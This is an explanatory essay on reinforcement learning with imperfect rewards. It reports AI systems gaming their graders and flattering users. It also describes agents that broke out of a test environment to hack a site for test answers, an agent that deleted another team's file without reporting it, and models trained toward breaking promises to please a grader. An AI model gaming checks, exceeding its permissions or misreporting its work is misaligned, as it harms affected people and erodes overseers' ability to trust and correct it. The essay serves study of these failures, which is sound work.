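These calculations can filter huge numbers of ideas. *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics* (Osama, 2026) describes a search that narrowed 110,000 generated crystal structures to 80 candidates with the desired symmetry and magnetism. Further calculations confirmed that four of them were stable. No laboratory could have made all 110,000 crystals, but calculating that a crystal is stable doesn't provide a method for making it.

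In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models searched for materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 4.0 materials per run that passed the calculations, and the weakest model found 1.3. But across all seven models, only one material had a plausible synthesis route. The company is now trying to make the proposed materials in its own laboratory.

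In drug discovery, the usual stand-in is a docking score, which estimates how tightly a molecule will fit a protein. In 2019 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues made and tested 549 molecules that docking had picked out for a dopamine receptor. Molecules with better scores bound more often, but most of those with good scores did not bind. A drug must not only bind to its target but also reach it in the body without doing harm.

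When successes are rare, even a fairly accurate test will pass mostly failures. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, and a calculation passes 90% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it passes 90 good ones and 4,995 bad ones, so about one in 57 of those that pass will work. This is still useful in a search, because without the calculation the laboratory would find a success only about once in 1,000 tries. The calculation is much worse as a reward for training, because more than 98% of the rewards would go to candidates that don't work.

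Biomedical experiments have a milder version of the same problem. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test as "slow, costly, and partially informative". It proposes that AI keep reviewing hypotheses as results come in and record which hypothesis led to each experiment, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

### Concepts that take a century to prove useful

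Experiments can test a claim about a material or a protein, but they can't quickly show whether a new concept will prove fruitful, the question Ord raised about mathematics. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that it can take a hundred years to verify that a concept was worth having. Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, supports this with the history of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

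In the 18th century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that symmetry might explain why nobody could find a general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists. Évariste Galois then developed the idea of symmetry much further, but his papers were incomplete and hard to follow, and reviewers rejected them. He died young, and Joseph Liouville recognized the value of his notes only about twenty years later. About twenty years after that, Camille Jordan developed them into something like modern group theory. In the 20th century, Murray Gell-Mann used groups to predict the existence of quarks.

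Galois would have earned little credit under a reward for solving open problems, since Abel had already settled the main question. Expert judges would also have given him little credit, because the experts of the time turned his papers down. Sanderson cites Einstein's general relativity as a concept that was accepted much faster. Sanderson also wonders whether a training system could reward ideas that explain a lot with few concepts. A program might be able to score this immediately, but Sanderson expects such elegance to be hard to measure.

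## First disputed question: do checks and judges stay reliable when a model is trained against them?

Developers usually test a check or a judge on existing attempts, but training changes the attempts. RL makes high-scoring behaviour more common whether or not it deserves the score, so a scoring mistake that was too rare to matter in the test can come to affect most of the policy's attempts. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation when the model's real performance falls while its score keeps rising.

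The formula given earlier for the ideal result of RLHF shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a judge correctly gives ordinary answers a score of 0.5 but wrongly gives 1.0 to any answer that contains a certain flattering phrase. The phrase appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, so the judge is right 99% of the time. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.5/0.1) = 148, from 1:99 to about 148:99. The phrase then appears in about 60% of answers, so the judge is right only about 40% of the time.

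Most researchers accept that a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the checks and judges it is trained against. They disagree about whether developers can find and fix those mistakes faster than increasingly capable models exploit them.

### The rise and fall of the true score

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each smaller model.

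The smaller model's score kept going up. The true score rose at first and then fell, roughly according to

true score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The number a describes the early gains, and b describes how much the reward model's errors cost as the policy moves away. The true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d.

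With larger reward models, a stayed about the same and b shrank. For illustration, if a is 1, the true score peaks at 1.8 (d = 4.5) when b is 0.4, and at 3.1 (d = 10.3) when b is 0.3. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore leaves much more room for useful training. More labels helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty did no more than stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

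Random scoring errors can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus noise, both follow bell curves, and the variance of quality is four times that of the noise. Answers that score 10 points above average are then, on average, 8 points better than average. Training improves quality less than the score suggests, but still improves it. Quality falls only if the score stops predicting quality for the kinds of answers that training pushes the model toward. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

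Gao and colleagues also compared policies of two sizes and found that the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. But both were GPT-3 models, too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and the researchers cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In that experiment, anyone who could see the true score would have noticed the problem. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) described a fault that can grow while the true success rate is rising.

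Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. The researchers trained this policy on scores from Robometer, the judge of robot video discussed earlier. On average over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of pulling the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points.

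Training the policy on the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened raised success by 13.9 points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The task and training method were the same, so Robometer's scores must have caused the difference. RoboReward, another video judge, had the same fault. Training on its scores raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

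The usual accuracy test had given no warning. It measures how often a judge scores a random success above a random failure, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect record. Robometer got 0.850. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 0.539. The overall result looked good because in about 83% of failures the robot had not opened either drawer far, and Robometer easily told these apart from successes:

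0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer's scores evidently depended on whether a drawer was opening, but little on which one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

### Predicting the fault before training

Luo and colleagues derived a rule from the same formula for the ideal policy. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of the attempts it can replace. A wrong-drawer attempt can replace any other attempt. Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts, so the rule predicts that they will become more common.

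The formula also gives approximate numbers. This example uses β = 0.5 and treats all attempts with the same outcome as if they had the same score:

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | exp(score / 0.5) | Predicted share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

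The measured shares after training were 27.4% for success and 25.0% for the wrong drawer. The value of β is only illustrative, so the close match is partly luck. Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but that didn't help much, because both outcomes became more common as the low-scoring failures became rarer.

In a second, harder test of the rule, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mostly replaced right ones, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. In one of three arrangements, Robometer scored wrong stacks 0.67 on average and right stacks 0.55. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase only in this arrangement. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% there and fell from 18% to zero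 in the other two.

The rule was right in all nine main studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It needs only 120 to 512 labelled attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. Its main weakness is that somebody must first name the fault and work out which attempts it can replace. It is also a guide only to light training. In some smaller experiments that pushed harder towards the highest scores, wrong-drawer attempts took over and success fell, as in the 2022 curves.

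### Putting the drawer back

After each attempt, the repair uses the simulator to return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and render the pictures again. Robometer then scores the new version. An attempt that only opened the upper drawer now looks like no progress, and its average score drops from 0.61 to 0.19. A simpler fix, giving zero to any attempt that moved an unnamed object, did not work for the drawers because the robot often nudges the other drawers while opening the right one.

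Luo and colleagues then tried the policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each kind of reward:

| Reward used in training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the real robot | Wrong drawer on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
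| Robometer with other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer training nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures on the real arm. The gap between it and the simulator's record was 14.2 points, with a margin of error of about 10. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

The study covers only two tasks, and the repair works only when the training attempts take place in a simulator, because a team practising on real robots can't move the drawer back in the video. The results also change how to interpret the earlier successes of video judges, because a robot may do the wrong thing more often even as its success rate rises.

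### Rubrics that reward saying more

Judges of text have similar problems, and a rubric can add another. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. They compared two judges, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used in the first rubric experiments, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

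The researchers measured how often all three outside models rejected the credit that the policy had just started to get for a criterion. With the weak judge, the share of rejected credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, without an upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge improved until the end of training.

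The weak judge accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, and counted a mention of the general topic as the specific claim. The strong judge made these kinds of mistakes about one seventh as often.

So far this is good evidence for better judges. But Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three outside models to compare the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. With the medical rubrics in hand, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, their ratings changed as follows:

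| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics themselves probably explain most of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Less than 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. An expert can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might be false, bloated or misleading. During training, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. A more accurate judge can't correct this, because it rewards the policy for exactly what the rubric asks for.

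The evidence about the cause is only correlational, since the researchers did not train with a more balanced rubric. The models that compared answers without a rubric may also give brevity more weight than a doctor would. Still, overall quality declined more than twice as much with the weak judge as with the strong one.

Once someone has noticed a fault like this, it may be easy to fix. Liu and colleagues found that 97% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, compared with about 4% before. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they added a penalty for length. The average answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. (The test cut off long answers, which may account for some of the rise.)

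### Flattery and cheating in released models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and praised bad ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

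As with the drawers, the measures the developers were watching improved while a fault they weren't counting got worse. The ratings came from people using the deployed system, so feedback from deployment can mislead training just as a trained judge can.

Agents can cheat more actively. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test.

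The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

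| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All of these companies train their models with RL, so such large differences suggest that RL doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. But Gray Swan tests finished models, so its figures can't show whether the best ones did well because of more accurate rewards, better safety training or something else. A model may also have a low rate partly because it can recognise a test.

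### Models that side with their grader

A model may cheat because it has learned a particular trick, or because it works out what the grader rewards and does that. The second, called reward-seeking, is harder to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking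 a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The researchers ran similar tests with harmless coding habits, such as a preference for double quotes. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. The results changed much less when the documents set users against developers without mentioning a grader.

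Learning to cheat made this tendency stronger. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests during training. Its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a single course project, and Olmo 3 may not have had enough RL for the effect to develop.

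### Why varied training might encourage it

A rule much like the one for the robots seems to describe how habits spread in language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts changes during RL from how common a behaviour is beforehand and how much better it scores than the alternatives:

increase in log-weight per batch = constant × share of attempts × average advantage

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research develop a more general framework for the pressures that make a trait more common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to study one possible pressure. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

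A simplified example shows why. Suppose a habit's odds grow by 2% in every batch where it helps, and training lasts 1,000 batches. A trick that works on one kind of task starts with odds of 1 to 100. The general habit of working out what the grader rewards starts at 1 to a million. If all the training uses that one kind of task, the odds of both habits grow about 400 million times, and the trick's odds remain 10,000 times higher. If the training covers 100 kinds of task equally, the trick helps in only 10 batches and its odds grow by 22%. The general habit helps in all 1,000 and ends with odds of about 400 to 1.

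The toy model in *Physics of RL* behaved similarly. However rare reward-seeking was at the start, enough variety in training could make it dominant.

Doing the task properly also works everywhere, and it starts out far more common. Reward-seeking scores better only where the grader makes mistakes, so more accurate graders should make training favour it less. But they can't eliminate a reward-seeking habit that already exists, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards still gets full marks.

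### Christiano's argument and the replies to it

Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to buy a product, but badly for goals where people have to rely on careful thought, such as helping that person understand what is good for them. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so he expected progress on easily measured goals to outrun progress on the rest. Reported crime might fall, for example, without people being any safer. He expected people to notice some of these gaps and improve the measures, but systems would then optimise the improved measures too, and in time people would find it harder to tell what had gone wrong.

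The rubric study is a small example of the first part of this argument, since completeness improved while factual correctness got worse. The second part is more speculative. In the cases so far, people did find the fault, and in several they had a fix within the same study.

The most popular reply is to build better judges. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the model learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, which was harder to exploit. They also had to include harmless targets to prevent false alarms. After this training, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 did as well as the much larger Opus 4.6. A better judge worked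 here, but only after two scoring methods had failed. Rosu and Wang also knew the right answers because they had planted the bad behaviours themselves, whereas Christiano's argument is about work where nobody knows the right answers.

A second reply is to collect fresh human labels as the policy changes. According to the 2022 curves, splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final true score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers have often taken the reward model as given, without asking how far its data allow a policy to move. Fresh labels help only when people can see the fault. Anyone watching the video can tell the robot has opened the wrong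 drawer, but a labeller without medical training may well prefer a long answer that contains a false claim.

Developers can also combine several signals, so that the policy has to satisfy all of them. This works when the signals make different mistakes, as a rubric and a length penalty do, but two language-model judges often make the same mistakes. Adding a signal can also weaken one that was working, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

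A more modest defence is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 training steps of the point where the outside models' scores peaked. The method needs no second judge, but it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

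### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would train a series of increasingly capable policies, each against the best judge available at the time, and continue training well past the usual stopping point. Experts who had never seen the rubric would rate the results. If real quality kept improving for longer with each generation, judges would be keeping up with the models they train. If it peaked earlier each time, that would support Christiano's worry. The 2022 study can't settle this because it compared only two policies, and neither could have deliberately deceived its judge.

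Developers could also test the prediction rule on large language models by publishing, before training starts, a list of faults they expect to grow. Faults that grew without being on the list would be the most informative, because nobody can apply the rule to a fault they haven't thought of. To study reward-seeking, researchers would need to train copies of one model with the same amount of computing, changing only the variety of the tasks and the accuracy of the graders, and then give each copy the broken-promise test.

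## Second disputed question: can results that arrive late be used sooner?

Even an accurate result is hard to learn from if it comes late. Tests can check an agent's code seconds after the agent finishes, but a new business may take years to succeed or fail, and by then its founders have made thousands of decisions. Researchers have several ideas for how to learn before the final result arrives, or learn more from it once it does, but they disagree about how much of the problem these ideas solve.

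### How much one result can teach

Bits measure how much a result tells somebody who couldn't predict it. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it passed or failed gives on average

information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A policy that succeeds half the time gets 1 bit per result, the maximum. A policy that nearly always fails gets much less, because another failure is expected. The last column assumes each attempt takes ten hours.

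| Chance of success | Bits per result | Time for one copy to collect 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10 hours |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21 hours |
| 1% | 0.08 | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 5 weeks |

Running more copies solves only part of this. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 copies produce about 80 bits every ten hours. But RL works in rounds, and each round needs attempts by the latest version of the policy. If training takes 100 rounds, it lasts about six weeks with ten-hour attempts and more than eight years with month-long attempts, however many copies run at once.

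Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the results then come from an outdated policy. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), even moderately outdated attempts can make RL on language models stall or collapse. Older systems that learned Atari games from scratch could use recordings of almost any age.

### Which of a thousand decisions mattered

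A pass or fail result also doesn't show which actions caused it. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit and relies on averages, because over enough attempts, helpful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures.

This can take many attempts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 either-or decisions at random and succeeds half the time. If one decision changes the success rate by 10 percentage points, about 400 attempts are enough to tell its effect from chance (a difference of two standard errors). If it changes the rate by 1 point, it takes about 40,000. The same attempts can test every decision at once, but about 45 out of 1,000 irrelevant decisions would pass the test by chance. Longer tasks make this worse because they contain more decisions and allow fewer attempts.

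### Are a few bits enough?

Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information models get from RL and from pretraining. During most of pretraining, each token of text gives a model about 3 bits of new information. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets a result receives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens. RL would then provide roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing. Ord also cites Steve Newman, who points out that a model learning to run month-long projects would get only one bit from each.

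Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in 2025 and stressed how badly RL suits an untrained model. Suppose such a model has to complete "The capital of France is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Pretraining shows it the right answer, which is worth about 17 bits. Under RL, it would guess, almost certainly wrongly, and get about 0.0002 bits from the feedback.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* replies that most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with the task, while a result is entirely about it. A model that learns to predict a web page spends much of its effort on incidental wording. The essay points out that RL sometimes brings large gains within ten updates. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well than RL, even though it gives the model a signal at every token, which suggests that the number of bits is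 not all that matters.

Both sides accept important limits to their arguments. According to the essay, RL works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time, and it couldn't teach a language from nothing. Ord accepts that some bits are worth far more than others and that partial scores could supply more of the valuable ones. Dwarkesh Patel has since written that learning little per attempt may be an advantage, because a small, targeted update leaves the model's other abilities intact.

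The reply explains why RL works when a model can make many attempts quickly, but relevant bits don't arrive sooner than irrelevant ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a pretrained model to 72.2% on school mathematics with a program of 4,358 bits. Getting that much information from pass-or-fail results alone would take at least 4,358 of them. A lab can collect that many coding results in an afternoon, but an agent that closes one company's accounts each month would need 363 years to produce them.

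### Predicting the result partway through

A value function, like the one in Physical Intelligence's Recap, estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. If the function predicts the chance of success, training can credit each step with the change in that prediction.

Suppose an agent spends ten hours on a program that fails its tests:

| Hours | What the agent does | Predicted success afterwards | Credit |
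|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50% | |
| 1 | Reads the specification carefully | 55% | +5 |
| 2 | Chooses an unsuitable data format | 20% | −35 |
| 3–9 | Writes the code | 15% | −5 |
| 10 | Runs the tests, which fail | 0% | −15 |

The credits add up to −50 points, which is the actual result minus the first prediction, so the method divides up the final result rather than setting a new goal. If developers trust the predictions, they can also stop the attempt after two hours and train on what they have learned from it so far.

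The value function has to learn from finished attempts, though. Developers can produce thousands of ten-hour coding attempts, but nobody has thousands of comparable attempts at running a business for five years. Its predictions also go out of date as the policy changes.

Researchers disagree about how well value functions work for language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says they do worse than methods like GRPO, and suggests that systematic errors harm a highly trained model more than a less trained one. But in 2025, researchers at ByteDance reported that a 32-billion-parameter model they trained with a carefully prepared value function scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME. The best earlier GRPO-type method had scored 50 with the same starting model. Some of the failures may therefore come from poorly trained value functions.

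GRPO doesn't need a value function because it compares several attempts at the same task. A law firm can't argue the same case several times and compare the verdicts, so value functions are probably most useful for tasks like this, where GRPO can't work.

### Rewarding milestones

Developers can also reward progress directly, as Bansal and colleagues did when they gave search queries graded scores instead of a pass or fail. But a poorly designed progress reward teaches the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a year later that a reward equal to the change in a progress score avoids this problem. A cyclist that turns back loses the reward it gained by moving closer, so the extra reward doesn't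 change which policy is best.

Someone also has to measure the progress. While developing R1, DeepSeek's researchers tried scoring individual reasoning steps but gave up because they found it hard to define a step, tell whether it was correct, and stop the policy from exploiting the scorer.

Steps in the physical world are easier to see. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, trained simulated robots to find and fetch objects in houses. A language model turned the instruction and a description of the house into an ordered list of subgoals. A vision-language model then estimated the robot's progress, from 0 to 1, based on its camera images. The robot got a reward only when this estimate exceeded its previous best, so the robot couldn't earn more by repeating a step.

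Under this rule, a single overestimate can distort the rewards. Suppose the model briefly mistakes another object for the target, so its estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The robot gets a reward of 0.8 without making any progress, and then no reward for real progress until the estimate passes 0.9. The researchers removed such spikes by comparing each estimate with the ones before and after it, which they could do because they had already recorded the whole attempt.

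They used these scores for only 200,000 of the 50 million training steps, to give the value function a good start. After that, the robot got a reward for finishing the task and a smaller one at every step for being confident in its choice of action. Success rates rose by up to 56 percentage points over the original policy. But they were at most 5 points higher than with the best earlier RL methods, which rewarded only the final result, and at most 10 points higher on unfamiliar tasks. The milestone scores mainly helped the robots finish more efficiently, while the confidence reward did more to raise their success rate. The extra rewards helped, but most of the improvement apparently came from learning from the final result.

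Using a milestone also means assuming that reaching it makes success more likely. For a robot that has to fetch a clock, seeing the clock and moving towards it is clearly progress. But hiring 50 people might help a start-up or ruin it.

### Keeping what a long session taught

A long attempt contains far more information than its final result. An agent that spends a week in a company's systems sees error messages, complaints and corrections. It can use these while they remain in its context (the text available to it), but it loses them when the session ends.

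Keeping everything in context would be expensive. By Dwarkesh Patel's calculation, the language model Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. In training, it had only 0.075 bits of weights for every token it read, about 35 million times less. Patel describes on-policy self-distillation as a way to move the useful part of a session into the weights:

1. The model works through a long session and picks up information along the way.
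2. A fresh copy, which hasn't seen that session, attempts a task.
3. At each token the fresh copy writes, the software checks what the experienced copy would have predicted there.
4. Training moves the fresh copy's probabilities towards the experienced copy's.

Suppose the experienced copy has learned that a company's test server corrupts large files. Before an upload, it assigns a 90% probability to splitting the file first, while the fresh copy assigns it 5%. Training raises the fresh copy's probability. The fresh copy gets a signal at every token, and nobody has to score the attempt. But after the fresh copy's first mistake, everything it does follows from that mistake, so the comparison becomes less useful. One proposed fix is to have the experienced copy rewrite the attempt from the mistake onward.

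Patel doesn't offer an experiment, but others have tested related methods. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used one copy of a model, which could see a worked demonstration, to teach another copy that couldn't. The second copy learned new tasks better than with ordinary imitation and forgot fewer old skills. The Qwen team had earlier tested training with a signal at every token, though with a larger model as the teacher. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME after 1,800 GPU-hours of this training, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of RL.

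However, the experienced copy has information only about what happened in its session. If it drafted a contract with a clause that will cause a lawsuit in three years, it will train the fresh copy to draft the same clause. Patel imagines users giving each week's work a thumbs-up before the model learns from it. That would provide only one bit of feedback a week, and this kind of rating helped make ChatGPT flatter people.

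### Questions that history has already answered

Forecasters normally wait months to find out whether they were right. A model can avoid the wait by practising on old questions. Developers give it a question from the past together with news from before that date, ask for a probability, and score it against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Each question still gives at most 1 bit, but the outcomes are already known, so a model can practise on thousands of questions in a day.

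In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on prediction-market questions and related headlines. Its forecasts were at least as accurate as those of OpenAI's much larger o1, and its probabilities were closer to how often events actually happened. The team estimated that betting on the model's forecasts would have returned over 10%.

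The answers can leak. The model may have read about the event in pretraining, or an old news page may include a later update. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If a training set includes only resolved questions, the answer to "Will this happen by 2040?" must be yes, because the question can't resolve to no before 2040. A model that trains on leaked answers learns to remember or detect them, and its scores on old questions will greatly overstate how well it predicts new ones.

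Live contests avoid this, because nobody knows the answers yet. According to Agence France-Presse, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but was 20 points a year before that. These contests don't measure how much of the improvement came from training on resolved questions.

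Replaying history works for forecasts because a forecast doesn't change the event. It works much less well for actions, because records show how a company did after it raised its prices but not how it would have done otherwise. A good forecaster could still serve as a value function, for instance by estimating a lawsuit's chance of success after each filing, as long as the proposed action resembles ones people have tried.

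### Early measurements in place of late ones

Medical researchers often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a result they would have to wait for. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set a strict condition for using one. Once the early measurement is known, information about which treatment a patient received must not help predict the late result any further. In other words, the early measurement must account for the treatment's whole effect on the late result.

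A single measurement rarely meets this condition, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a "surrogate index". Researchers use older records to learn how the early measurements predict the late outcome, then apply that prediction to the people in a new experiment. Suppose people who had a job 18 months after a training course worked 70% of the time over nine years, and those without a job worked 30% of the time. If a new course raises the share with a job at 18 months from 40% to 50%, the predicted share of time worked over nine years rises by 4 percentage points, which is 10% of the 40-point difference.

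The economists applied their method to a job-training experiment in California and found that early employment records would have let researchers estimate the training's nine-year effect after a year and a half, with a 35% smaller standard error. The method still assumes that the early measurements capture the whole effect and that they predict the late outcome as well now as they did in the older records.

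The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly this can go wrong. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then gave some the drug and others a placebo. In the 1991 results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

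The drugs improved the early measurement, the count of extra heartbeats, but they also caused fatal heart rhythms that the count didn't capture. An RL system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe the drugs. It would also have searched much harder than doctors for whatever suppressed the beats most, so a surrogate that is good enough for comparing two treatments may be unreliable as a reward.

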